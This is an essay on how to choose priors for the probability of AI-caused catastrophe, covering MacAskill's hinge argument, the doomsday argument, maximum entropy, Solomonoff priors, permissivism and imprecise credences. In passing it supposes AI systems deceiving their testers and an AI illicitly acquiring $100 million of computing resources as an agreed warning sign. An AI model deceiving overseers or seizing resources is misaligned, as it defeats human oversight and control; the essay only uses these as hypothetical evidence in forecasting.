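People also divide probability evenly over time. The philosopher William MacAskill does so in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), which asks whether the present is the most influential time there will ever be. MacAskill calls a time influential if spending extra resources then would do unusually large amounts of good for the long-run future. If humanity could last another million years, or 10,000 centuries, an even division gives each century a 0.01% chance of being the most influential. MacAskill accepts that evidence can raise this figure for our own century, but thinks the available evidence isn't nearly strong enough to make it likely that ours is the most influential.

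This prior doesn't limit how high the risk of extinction can be, although many worries about AI seem to conflict with it because they imply that people alive now will decide everything that comes after. This century could be the thirtieth most influential and still carry a 10% risk of extinction.

Toby Ord, who also works on existential risk, replied that the prior should favour early centuries. Some decisive events can happen only once, and after human extinction no later century has any influence at all. If every century has the same chance *h* of containing the decisive event, the probability that it falls in century *n* is

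$$h(1-h)^{n-1}$$

This gets smaller as *n* grows. It also means that the probability for our own century depends on *h*, not on the length of the future. Ord's reply seems right about extinction, but it doesn't settle the value of *h*. Laplace's rule puts *h* at about 0.05% if we count the 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* as trials without a decisive event, and at about 1% if we count only the 100 or so centuries since farming began.

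Andreas Mogensen, in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2023), rejects MacAskill's arguments and finds important ambiguities in the definition of an influential time. If a whole generation might be able to prevent a disaster that one additional donor could hardly affect, it's unclear whether that generation's century counts as influential.

*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* says there should be at least a 1% chance of superintelligence arriving within five years. One reader replied, reasoning much as MacAskill did, that there are a great many possible decades, so the prior for any particular one should be very small. But the evidence distinguishes the decades. Nobody could have built superintelligence in the 1520s, whereas companies are now spending enormous sums trying to build it. An even division is also impossible if the future has no known end. The probabilities would add up to more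 than 1 if every decade had the same positive probability, and to zero if every decade had zero.

The doomsday argument uses the same kind of reasoning to reach a much gloomier result. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes the argument and rejects it. Someone alive today is roughly the 60 billionth human. If they treat themselves as a random pick from all the humans who will ever live, that position is more probable if the total is small.

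Suppose the total number of humans who will ever be born is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. The chance of being the 60 billionth is one in 200 billion in the first case and one in 200 trillion in the second, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter future. A person who began with a 1% credence in the shorter future ends with 91%.

MacAskill's prior and the doomsday argument both treat us as a random sample from history, but they conflict. MacAskill assumes a long future and concludes that our time is probably not special. The doomsday argument implies that the future probably isn't long, which leaves fewer centuries that could be special instead of ours. Anyone who uses one needs a reason for not using the other.

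Neal regards the doomsday argument as absurd because its answer depends on whom we count. Including Neanderthals, or whatever intelligent beings come after humans, changes the result, although that choice expresses no belief about what will happen to anybody. The best-known way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to treat one's own existence as evidence that many people exist. This multiplies the odds of a future with 1,000 times as many people by 1,000, which exactly cancels the shift and returns the person to 1%. But the same rule would favour a theory of the universe with ten trillion intelligent species over one with ten by a trillion to one, whatever astronomers observed. Neal avoids both problems by updating on everything a person remembers, without treating that person as a random sample of anything. In most cases the answers match those of the cancelling rule, so the doomsday argument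 has no effect.

In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) defends a version of the argument meant to survive the cancelling rule. It gives a 0.2% yearly risk of global catastrophe, or about 18% over a century. Simpson finds it paradoxical that the cancelling rule would lead everyone who used it to believe they lived unusually early in human history, which can't be true of most of them.

Simpson also shows that nobody can be neutral about everything. At the time, Slovakia, with 5.4 million people, was in the middle of a list of the world's countries ranked by population, but half of all people lived in countries at least as large as Pakistan, which had 192 million. A person who had forgotten where they were born might claim to be neutral about both countries and people, with a 50% chance of coming from a country smaller than Slovakia and a 50% chance of coming from one larger than Pakistan. That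 leaves no probability for the countries in between, where over 48% of people lived, so an even division over countries and an even division over people can't both be right. Population figures show that the division over people is the better one here, but no such figures exist for the length of human history.

### Whether ignorance supports any number

If the effects of AI are unpredictable, that isn't a reason to expect good ones. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander used the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for reasoning that because nobody knows what AI will do, it will probably be fine. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody could foresee the effects of such a large change and that society should go ahead with it. Cowen had other reasons for going ahead, including the disadvantages of falling behind.

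Alexander's criticism is persuasive. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% claims to know a great deal, because that figure implies that things would go well 9,999 times out of 10,000. In the framework of *AI Survival Stories*, reaching it takes 90% confidence in each of four separate layers. Ignorance alone can't justify a number that low, though good evidence might.

He went further and suggested that total uncertainty about a claim should mean a credence of 50%. His example was a question in made-up words, whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". The rule fails once claims have some content, even though it seems natural for a meaningless question. Suppose someone is equally ignorant about whether AI will wipe out humanity with a disease, with nuclear weapons or by taking over the food supply. Only one of these can be what wipes out humanity, so their probabilities can't total more than 100%, but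 giving each 50% makes 150%. If the three share 50% instead, each gets about 17%, but the person has then chosen to be neutral about whether any of the three will happen rather than about each one separately.

A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a simpler example. Someone about to roll a six-sided die has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6, if the hidden sides are all blank, to 4/6, if they all have stars. Treating each hidden side as equally likely to be starred or blank gives 5/12. Assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones gives 1/3. The three visible sides rule out a chance of zero or one but don't determine which of the remaining numbers is right.

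So ignorance doesn't support a prior of 50%, 20%, 6.25% or near zero. Even splits work when we know something about the world that determines which possibilities to treat equally. The shape of a die does this, as does the detective's knowledge that people commit murders. Because the detective divides probability among people, listing "guilty and left-handed" and "guilty and right-handed" as separate possibilities wouldn't double a resident's probability of guilt. For AI, we have no comparable basis for choosing between two outcomes, five outcomes and four layers of protection. Objective Bayesians have proposed general rules for making such choices, such as choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy (roughly, the least committal one) or giving more probability to simpler hypotheses.

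## Objective Bayesianism: is there one correct prior?

Objective Bayesians think that rational rules beyond the axioms of probability determine or nearly determine the right prior for a given body of evidence. The best argument for this view is that without such rules, nobody could criticise a credence in extinction by 2036 of 99.99% or of one in a trillion, since the axioms permit both. Yet people who call Hubinger's 10% baseless and people who call 0.12% complacent both assume a standard beyond the axioms.

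Ordinary cases suggest that there is a correct prior. Suppose a person has watched a symmetrical coin land heads about half the time and still gives heads a 1% chance on the next toss. This breaks no axiom of probability, but nearly everyone would call it a mistake. Objective Bayesians try to state enough rules to exclude such mistakes and to settle harder cases too.

### The least committal credences

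The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the best-known rule in 1957. A person should adopt the probabilities with the greatest entropy among all those that fit what they know. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had defined the entropy of a set of probabilities as

$$H(P)=-\sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\log_2 P(\omega)$$

where the sum runs over the basic outcomes *ω*. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and highest when all outcomes are equally probable. Jaynes argued that any choice with lower entropy would amount to assuming information that the person doesn't have.

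The philosopher Jon Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, builds this rule into a system with three norms:

1. Credences must obey the laws of probability. A person's credence that the next card is black must equal their credence in a spade plus their credence in a club.
2. Credences must match known chances. Someone who has established that the deck is complete should be 25% confident that the next card is a club.
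3. Credences should otherwise equivocate, which means being as even as the other two norms allow.

Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes, and we know only that the first has a 10% chance. The norms assign 10% to the first outcome and 30% to each of the others. This distribution has an entropy of about 1.90 bits, whereas splitting the remaining 90% into 50%, 30% and 10% would lower it to 1.69.

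Williamson defends equivocation as protection against avoidable losses. Suppose a person's penalty is −log₂ of the probability they gave to what happens. Someone who gave the outcome 50% loses 1 point, and someone who gave it 1% loses 6.6. Williamson reports a proof that, in a large class of cases, the credences with the greatest entropy minimize the worst-case expected penalty.

For example, suppose a doctor knows only that a patient's chance of having a certain disease is between 10% and 40%. If the doctor's credence is 40%, the expected penalty is at most 0.97 for a true chance anywhere in that range. If it is 25%, the expected penalty can reach 1.05. Williamson's rule therefore gives 40%, the permitted value closest to 50%.

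This is a good argument for someone who wants to guard against the worst case. But a doctor who suspects the chance is closer to 10% would expect to do better with a lower credence, and the proof gives no reason to ignore that suspicion.

### Williamson's norms applied to AI catastrophe

For example, the first norm requires someone's credences that AI will and will not cause human extinction by 2070 to add up to 100%, but it allows any credence in extinction from 0% to 100%.

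The second norm requires a known chance, or at least known limits on it, and nobody has established either for AI. To apply the norm anyway, one could assume that Freitas-Groff's range of priors, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, marks those limits. That assumption is generous, because the range came from a disputed set of reference classes.

The third norm then requires the forecaster to spread credence as evenly as those limits permit. This requires a list of basic outcomes, which the evidence doesn't supply.

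| Basic outcomes on the list | Credence in extinction with no limits | Credence if the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, survival | 50% | 16.7% |
| Nine ways to go extinct, survival | 90% | 16.7% |
| Extinction, four ways to survive | 20% | 16.7% |
| Extinction, nine ways to survive | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction, 99 ways to survive | 1% | 1% |

In the first three rows, an even split would exceed the upper limit, so the credence in the last column stops at that limit and the rest of the range has no effect. Raising the lower limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 would leave these forecasters at 16.7%. In the last two rows, the credence depends only on how many survival scenarios the forecaster happens to distinguish.

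The mathematician Olle Häggström raised the same objection to the doctor's 40%. In *How objective is objective Bayesianism*, his review of Williamson's 2010 book, he divides healthy people into those who could catch the disease and those who are immune. With three possible outcomes, the answer falls from 40% to 33.3%. Further distinctions like this can put it anywhere between 10% and 40%.

Williamson replies that the list should contain the basic possibilities that a person's language can express. He argues that languages change as people try to describe the world efficiently, so a language contains implicit evidence about the world. For example, if a language has dozens of words for snow, we can infer something about the local weather. Häggström calls the argument feeble, because the world also affects our dreams and prejudices, and we don't treat those as evidence.

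Williamson's argument is reasonable for weather and disease, because people have used the vocabulary of those subjects for centuries and dropped many words that didn't help. The vocabulary of AI catastrophe hasn't been tested this way. People coined terms such as "takeover" and "misalignment" to discuss systems that didn't exist yet, and many of them were already worried. If this vocabulary distinguishes many kinds of catastrophe but only one kind of safety, that mostly reflects what its users have been thinking about.

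A cleverer rule for choosing priors is unlikely to help. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller showed in 1995 that if a rule narrows credences beyond what the evidence requires and also ignores irrelevant information, its results will depend on the language used to describe the problem.

Objective Bayesians also disagree about what to spread credence over, as *Invariant Equivocation* discusses. Williamson spreads it over outcomes, while *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian* (2015) spreads it over hypotheses about the chance. An even spread over chances from 10% to 40% would give the doctor 25%. For AI, an even spread from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 gives about 8.3%, half of Williamson's figure. But a forecaster could also spread credence evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 is as probable as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in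 100. That gives about 2.2%, so, as in the cube factory example, the answer depends on which scale the forecaster uses.

Williamson doesn't claim to have found the single correct prior. In *Objective Bayesianism*, a summary of his current views, he rejects the assumption that evidence always determines a unique set of rational credences.

### Learning from experience

Spreading credence evenly over very detailed possibilities can also stop a person from learning. Häggström imagines a picture of a trillion pixels, each black or white, and gives every possible picture the same probability. Nearly all such pictures look uniformly grey, so a viewer with this prior is almost certain the picture will look grey. If three quarters turn out to be pure black, the viewer will still expect the last quarter to be grey.

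The same thing would happen with tests of an AI system. Suppose a forecaster lists every possible combination of good and bad behaviour in 1,000 tests and then in real use, and gives each combination the same probability. After 1,000 good results, two combinations remain, one with good behaviour in real use and one with bad. The forecaster's credence in bad behaviour in real use is still 50%, as it was before the tests.

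The philosopher Rudolf Carnap avoided this by making the speed of learning adjustable. If an event has happened *m* times in *k* trials, his formula for the probability that it happens next time is

$$\frac{m+\lambda/2}{k+\lambda}$$

A larger *λ* makes a person learn more slowly. Applying the formula to Freitas-Groff's 81 threatening inventions, none of which ended humanity, gives the following risks for the next one:

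| *λ* | Risk from the next threatening invention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.61% (the Jeffreys prior) |
| 2 | 1.2% (Laplace's rule) |
| 100 | 27.6% |
| Infinite | 50% |

Williamson points out that Carnap gave little concrete guidance on choosing *λ*. Williamson himself leaves learning to statistics. A statistician uses the record to find an interval for the chance, and maximum entropy then selects a credence within it. Häggström objects that this treats the hardest part of the problem as a black box. The objection is especially serious for AI, because most of the disagreement is about what the record of other technologies and species implies for the chance of catastrophe. Maximum entropy can't settle that disagreement, since it applies only after people have agreed on an interval.

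### Simplicity as a prior

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed a different approach in the 1960s. Treat each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the observations, and give simpler hypotheses more weight. If *K*(*h*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for hypothesis *h*, its prior weight is

$$w(h)=2^{-K(h)}$$

Each additional bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. Every hypothesis that a program can express gets some weight, so evidence could in principle confirm any of them. The prior also seems to give a mathematical form to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

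But a program's length depends on the programming language. Programs that use a complicated operation are shorter in a language with a built-in command for it. Anyone can translate between two languages by adding a translator program of fixed length, so the shortest programs for a hypothesis in the two languages can't differ in length by more than the translator. This limit is too loose to help much here. The 208-fold gap in odds between the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% corresponds to a difference of only 7.7 bits in program length, which is less than the 8 bits a single typed character usually takes up.

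Defenders reply that people who use different programming languages will eventually agree, because enough data overwhelms any fixed difference in program length. That is true of the exact Solomonoff prior, which no computer can calculate. Computers can approximate it, but different approximations don't always converge, so agreement isn't guaranteed for the priors people can use.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that the approach also fails on its own terms, because it is meant to meet two plausible requirements about computability and can't. The proof extends an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Roughly, for any prediction rule that a computer can follow, someone can construct a sequence in which the outcome at each step is the one to which the rule assigns lower probability. In an earlier paper, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg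 argues that the method doesn't justify Occam's razor either, and that its apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption that the world follows patterns a computer could generate.

Using this prior for AI would be harder still. "AI kills everyone by 2070" describes an outcome that many different programs would generate, so a forecaster would have to add up the weights of all those that also match everything observed so far. In practice, people instead judge which story sounds simpler. The second-species argument sounds simple if "a more capable agent takes control" counts as a single idea, but complicated if it has to be built from Carlsmith's six premises.

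### Whether the same evidence can support different credences

None of these methods produces one correct prior for AI catastrophe, though one might still exist without anyone knowing how to find it. In philosophy, "uniqueness" is the claim that a body of evidence always supports exactly one rational attitude to a proposition, and "permissivism" is the denial of that claim.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen defended permissivism with the example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Some of them may be irrational, but it seems unlikely that all those who are wrong are. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, adds that uniqueness requires implausible precision. It implies, for example, that there is an exact number of black ravens, say 28, that a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. Likewise, a 3.172% credence in AI catastrophe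 could be rational and a 3.173% credence a mistake. No familiar principle of reasoning is that precise, so a defender of uniqueness has to accept a huge number of unexplained facts about which credence is right.

One reply, based on a point by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is that people who disagree rarely have exactly the same evidence. Schoenfield thinks this can't explain the disagreement among palaeontologists, who share their evidence in books and papers. It better explains disagreement about AI. Hubinger has seen experiments inside Anthropic that outsiders haven't, and a historian of technology knows things that Hubinger doesn't. The spread in p(doom) is therefore weaker evidence for permissivism than the disagreement about dinosaurs.

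The philosopher Roger White argued that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. Suppose some evidence permits both believing a claim and disbelieving it, and a person has one pill that causes belief and another that causes disbelief. Taking a pill at random would give the person a belief that the evidence permits, so White asked why examining the evidence would be any better if permissivism is true. The same question arises if the pills produce credences of 0.12% and 20%.

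Schoenfield replies that rational people can differ in their epistemic standards, which for a Bayesian include their priors. People who hold a standard regard it as a good guide to the truth, so a forecaster should refuse the pill because it might cause a credence that conflicts with their standards. Even if the pill would also change those standards, the forecaster has reason to refuse, since they now expect the new standards to be less accurate.

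White's side can ask why the forecaster trusts those standards when others are equally rational. Schoenfield answers that nobody, including people who believe in uniqueness, can justify their most basic standards without using them. Robert Mark Simpson argues in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* (2017) that her reply doesn't solve the problem.

Schoenfield's answer deals with the pill example, but it requires a forecaster who puts the risk at 20% to regard the sceptics' standards as less accurate while admitting that they are just as rational. No track record on human extinction will ever show whose standards are more accurate.

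Many people in this debate could be in the position of a researcher who joined a group that worries about AI and now gives catastrophe 20%, but who learns that they would have said 0.1% on the same evidence if they had joined an economics department. Schoenfield argues that this discovery needn't lower the researcher's confidence, as long as the evidence permits both credences and both communities teach rational standards. Those conditions are demanding. If the group taught the researcher to overlook good objections, the researcher would have an ordinary reason to doubt the 20%.

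*An Argument For Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (2016) reports the philosopher Thomas Kelly's objection that White's arguments support only a weaker thesis than uniqueness. The arguments make it look absurd for one person to treat belief and disbelief as equally open to them, but they don't rule out two people with different standards rationally reaching different conclusions.

The larger problem for permissivists is to say how much the evidence permits. Schoenfield accepts that some evidence allows only one response. *New argument for uniqueness about evidential support* (2023) objects that permissivists have concentrated on finding counterexamples to uniqueness without explaining where permission ends. For AI catastrophe, that explanation would be more useful than a verdict on uniqueness. A view that permits both 1% and 10% is plausible. If it also permits one in a trillion, we can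 no longer use it to criticise anyone's estimate, and people originally wanted an objective prior so that they could do that.

### Whether evidence washes out the prior

Many Bayesians think the choice of prior matters little because evidence eventually "washes it out". Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that two people with different priors will almost certainly converge in the long run if they give zero probability to the same things and keep receiving evidence that separates the hypotheses. The theorem gives no upper limit on how long this takes.

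For a single body of evidence, Bayes' theorem shows exactly how much washing out takes place. If two people agree on the likelihood ratio, both multiply their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. Start with the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20%:

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Sceptic's credence | Worried person's credence | Ratio between their odds |
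|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 208 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 8.3 million | 1 in 40,000 | 208 |

With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the two people agree for most purposes, since both now expect a catastrophe. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change either person's probability of catastrophe, however much of it they see.

Two people can seem to agree even though the original gap between their priors remains. In the last row, both think a catastrophe is very unlikely, but if it would kill eight billion people, the sceptic's credence implies about 960 expected deaths and the worried person's about 200,000. Priors wash out in the sense that both credences approach 0 or 1, but that may not be enough for someone who cares about very small risks of very large losses.

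The table also assumes that the two people agree on the likelihood ratio. People often don't, and forecasters who have discussed the same evidence for weeks can still give very different probabilities. A convergence theorem doesn't help them if the evidence that would distinguish their hypotheses arrives only when the catastrophe happens.

### Futures that fit the same present

A 2026 argument combines this problem with the language dependence of Solomonoff's prior. Its conclusion is that AI catastrophe has no "canonical" probability, meaning one that stays about the same under every reasonable scientific framework. An asteroid impact does have one, because routine observations of orbits move astronomers towards the same estimate whatever they believed at first.

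The argument compares a scientific framework to a programming language. Doomed futures are easy to describe in a framework whose basic concepts include a powerful system pursuing the wrong aim, while safe futures are easier to describe in one whose basic concepts are institutions, incentives and gradual adjustment. Each framework therefore gives a higher prior to the futures it can describe more easily.

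Suppose one group of models gives catastrophe a 90% chance and another gives it 1%. A person whose framework describes the high-risk models in ten fewer bits favours them by 1,024 to 1. Averaging over both groups, that person gives catastrophe

$$\frac{1024}{1025}\times 0.9+\frac{1}{1025}\times 0.01\approx 89.9\%$$

If another framework gives the low-risk models the same ten-bit advantage, the probability of catastrophe is 1.1%, so the choice of framework can produce almost the whole range of estimates in dispute.

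Evidence could correct this only if it is more probable under one group of models than under the other. Another year of progress without a catastrophe may be equally probable under both. Some observations could push the two people in opposite directions. If a new AI system finds many security flaws in software, one person could see a dangerous capability and the other a tool for fixing the flaws. Their credences might then move closer together and further apart for a long time without settling.

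One critic of the argument replied that strong evidence is common. We can use physics to predict the result of an unprecedented impact, and we also know a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics, which people constantly draw on when they argue about AI. According to the critic, an ideal reasoner could use this knowledge to outweigh any reasonable prior, perhaps by simulating a million civilisations as they built superintelligence.

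The response was that scientists agree on how impacts work, whereas people disagree about which mechanisms would operate in a world with superintelligence. Both sides can also adjust their models until they fit everything observed so far equally well, so the likelihood ratio between the models is 1. More computing power wouldn't help, because a reasoner who simulates civilisations must first decide which mechanisms to include.

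The claim about language is sound, but it isn't much of a problem by itself. If evidence strongly favoured one group of models, it would soon outweigh a ten-bit difference between frameworks, since a likelihood ratio of 10,000 is about 13 bits. The conclusion depends mainly on the premise that present evidence hardly distinguishes between safe and doomed futures.

That premise is too strong, because a framework loses weight when its models have to be adjusted after the fact. Suppose that before any tests, 90% of the worried framework's models predicted that AI systems would deceive their testers, and only 10% of the sceptical framework's models did. Testers then observe deception. The surviving models on both sides fit the result equally well, so comparing only those models would miss the change in the odds between the frameworks. The sceptical framework has lost 90% of its weight and the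 worried one only 10%, which shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the worried framework.

Years without a catastrophe can also help distinguish between models. A model that assigns a 90% chance to catastrophe within ten years, at a constant yearly risk, implies only a 32% chance of getting through the first five years without one. Five such years would favor a model with negligible risk over this one by about 3 to 1.

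One can also always invent two models that agree about the past and disagree about the future. "The sun has always risen and will stop tomorrow" fits every past sunrise. Nobody concludes from this that tomorrow's sunrise has no canonical probability, because in every serious framework, the sun stopping is a far more complicated hypothesis than the sun continuing to rise. So the argument works only if reasonable frameworks also differ about AI by more bits than the evidence can supply, and nobody has measured either the size of that difference or how many bits the evidence can supply.

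Despite these objections, a weaker version of the argument holds. To draw conclusions about far more capable systems from tests on current ones, a forecaster needs a view about which patterns will continue, and the rival frameworks differ on this. The critic is right that we know a great deal that bears on this question, but hasn't shown that it is enough to make a reasonable sceptic and a reasonable worrier agree.

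The same 2026 argument includes a practical proposal that rivals agree in advance on a warning sign and what it would mean. Its example is an AI system that illicitly acquires $100 million of computing resources on its own. Suppose both sides agree that this has a 60% chance of happening by a certain date if a catastrophe is coming, and a 10% chance if not. If it happens, the worried person's probability of catastrophe rises from 20% to 60% and the sceptic's from 0.12% to 0.7%. If the date passes without it, the worried person's probability falls to 10%.

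The two people would still be far apart, since a shared likelihood ratio doesn't change the ratio between their odds. But several independent signs this strong could bring both of them close to certainty. Until then, objective Bayesian rules and the available evidence exclude some extreme priors but allow many others, so a forecaster can either choose one of those or report them all as a range.

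## Imprecise credences: a range instead of a number

A forecaster who reports every prior that the evidence leaves open has an imprecise credence, which is a belief state represented by a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose someone's credence in an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 runs from 0.1% to 25%, slightly wider than the gap between the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20%. This person thinks the evidence gives no good reason to prefer one number in the range to another, and isn't looking for a correct one within it.

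### Credal sets

The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set of probabilities a credal set. Each member assigns a precise probability to every claim under consideration and obeys the axioms of probability. People often compare the set to a committee whose members all have definite opinions, but which as a whole believes only what they all agree on.

The statistician Peter Walley developed much of the theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). The lower probability of a catastrophe *C* is the lowest value that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest (or the limits that those values approach). The two are linked:

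$$\overline{P}(C)=1-\underline{P}(\text{not }C)$$

So a range of 0.1% to 25% for catastrophe means a range of 75% to 99.9% for no catastrophe. The belief state is the whole set, and the ranges only summarize it. They don't show, for example, that a member of the set that assigns 25% to catastrophe must assign 75% to no catastrophe.

Precise judgements can also combine into an imprecise one. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four safeguards in *AI Survival Stories* a 50% chance of failing but has no idea how the failures are related. The probability that all four fail is 6.25% if the failures are independent, 50% if they always happen together, and zero if at least one safeguard always holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) derives the limits for two events and points out that choosing any single number between them means assuming a relationship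 for which the person has no evidence.

### Joyce's argument from thin evidence

The philosopher James Joyce argues that a precise credence is often more specific than the evidence justifies. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, explains the argument by asking how confident a person should be of drawing a black marble from each of three urns. Each urn holds 100 marbles. The first holds 50 black and 50 white. The second holds only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio. For the third, even the possible colours are unknown.

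The count settles the first case at 50%. The principle of indifference also gives 50% for the second urn. For the third, it gives 50% if the options are "black" and "not black", but one in eleven if they are the basic colour words of English. Joyce thinks that even if there were a right way to divide up the colours, any precise credence about the second or third urn would amount to acting on evidence the person doesn't have. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga quotes Joyce as calling imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence", but argues that they lead to bad choices between bets.

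Precise Bayesians have a good reply. A single probability function can record the difference between the two urns, because the two 50% credences change differently with new evidence. Suppose somebody draws a black marble from each urn, puts it back and prepares to draw again. Their credence in black stays at 50% for the first urn. For the second, it rises to about two thirds if they began by spreading credence evenly over the possible ratios.

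This answers the objection that precise credences can't distinguish strong evidence from weak, but I don't think it answers Joyce's main point. The figure of two thirds comes from the even spread. The Jeffreys prior would give about three quarters, and Carnap's formula with *λ* set to 100 would give 50.5%. The evidence about the urn doesn't favour any of these, just as the record of 81 safe inventions didn't settle how fast to learn from it.

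### Ranges that mean something else

People often give ranges without having imprecise credences. A pollster's error bar is a range for a quantity with a true value, such as the share of voters who support a tax, and the pollster usually thinks values near the middle are more likely than values near the ends. A precise Bayesian can also have an error bar for the risk per threatening invention and average over it to get a single credence. An imprecise credence doesn't assign weights to the values in its range, so they can't be averaged into a single credence.

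Having an imprecise credence is also different from not having done a calculation. Someone who hasn't worked out whether the twentieth decimal digit of pi is even may only feel able to say "it could go either way", but the answer follows from what they already know about pi (the digit is 6). By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes Levi as saying that refusing to give a definite probability may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't warrant one.

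A credence of exactly 50% differs from a range that includes 50%, because it is a definite judgement that two things are equally likely. Someone who is exactly 50% confident that a policy will help should move above 50% after hearing slight evidence in its favour. For someone whose credence ranges from 40% to 70%, the same evidence might shift the range to 41% to 71%, and they still couldn't say whether the policy is more likely to help than not.

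### DiGiovanni's case against best guesses

For example, DiGiovanni (2025) asks in *Should you go with your best guess?* whether working towards a pause in AI development would lower or raise existential risk. A pause might give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. But it might also come too early, while AI systems are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to carry over. Chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and make progress faster afterwards, or only the careful developers might comply.

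DiGiovanni imagines somebody who has considered all this carefully. The case for a pause doesn't seem to them stronger than the case against, or weaker, or exactly as strong. If forced to choose, they would say that a pause lowers the risk, but that answer feels arbitrary. DiGiovanni thinks such a person can reasonably suspend judgement, and that an answer given under pressure needn't be what they believe. About 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause. If the total rose to 40,000, that would slightly strengthen the case for a pause, but probably not enough to end the person's indecision.

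Averaging the range into a single number requires weights, and the person may be as undecided about those as about the original question. Equal weights don't help much, because the result depends on where one applies them. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a probability between 10% and 90%, where the second probability assumes that the first step has happened. The probability of both steps then ranges from 1% to 81%. The midpoint of that range is 41%, but averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 50% × 50%, or 25%.

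Some philosophers prefer to describe the person as uncertain about which precise credence the evidence supports. This again raises the question of how to weight the credences. If the person can say how likely each one is to be right, they can use those probabilities as weights and average the credences into a single number. If they can't, their credence about which one is right is itself imprecise.

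Defenders of best guesses also point out that precise forecasts about politics do better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that declining to choose a number is different from choosing one at random, so beating chance doesn't show that forecasters should always choose one. A person might also have an imprecise credence about whether skill at short-range political questions carries over to the distant future. This seems right, but the forecasters' record does count against very wide ranges on questions like those they answered.

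A more worrying objection is that people give a range only because they ran out of time to think. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2012 that evidence always supports a precise credence, and that people may have imprecise ones because their ability to calculate is limited. Ranges do shrink with effort. A person might start with 30% to 90%, get to 40% to 75% after a day's work, and have no way to tell whether another year would get them to a single number.

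I find this convincing about many of the ranges people give. If someone could halve their range by thinking for an afternoon, the evidence isn't what makes it so wide. But thinking can only settle a question that has an answer to work out, like the digit of pi, where everyone who calculates correctly gets 6. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would still have to choose a prior over theories of the world, and DiGiovanni doubts that simplicity or indifference would single one out. So some of the range from 0.1% to 25% probably reflects unfinished thinking, and some could remain however much thinking people did, but nobody knows how much of the range is of each kind.

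### Updating a range

The standard way to update an imprecise credence is to apply Bayes' theorem to every member of the set. Take the range from 0.1% to 25%, and suppose that new evidence is ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The odds at the two ends become

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times 10\approx 0.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.25}{0.75}\times 10\approx 3.33$$

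The odds convert back to probabilities of about 1% and 77%. The range has widened from 25 percentage points to 76, although the evidence was fairly strong and everyone agreed on what it meant.

The widening is partly an effect of the percentage scale. The odds at the top of the range are about 333 times those at the bottom, both before and after the update. Evidence pointing the other way, with a likelihood ratio of 1/10, would shrink the original range to between 0.01% and 3.2%. If the likelihood ratio is itself imprecise, the range can widen on the odds scale too. A ratio anywhere from 5 to 20 would turn a range of 0.1% to 25% into one of 0.5% to 87%.

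A drawback of updating each member separately is that members that predicted the evidence well gain no weight over those that predicted it badly. Suppose some members gave the new evidence a 90% chance of appearing and others gave it 1%. A precise forecaster who had been averaging those views would now put much more weight on the first group, as Davidson did with models of AI progress. The standard rule for credal sets instead keeps every member that gave the evidence any chance at all. Some statisticians have proposed removing members that predicted very badly, but this requires choosing a cut-off.

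### Whether the ends are arbitrary too

Joyce's objection to precise credences, that the evidence doesn't single out one number, seems to apply to imprecise credences too. A range needs two numbers, and it's unclear why the evidence would support 0.1% to 25% rather than 0.08% to 30%.

DiGiovanni accepts that the exact endpoints of a range are arbitrary. On this view, people's credences are vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains, so any exact model of them will be a little wrong. Formal limits are still useful because decisions sometimes require a calculation, and a range with rough ends is less arbitrary than a single number. Someone who reports 0.1% to 25%, for example, doesn't have to claim to know whether 2% is a better estimate than 6%.

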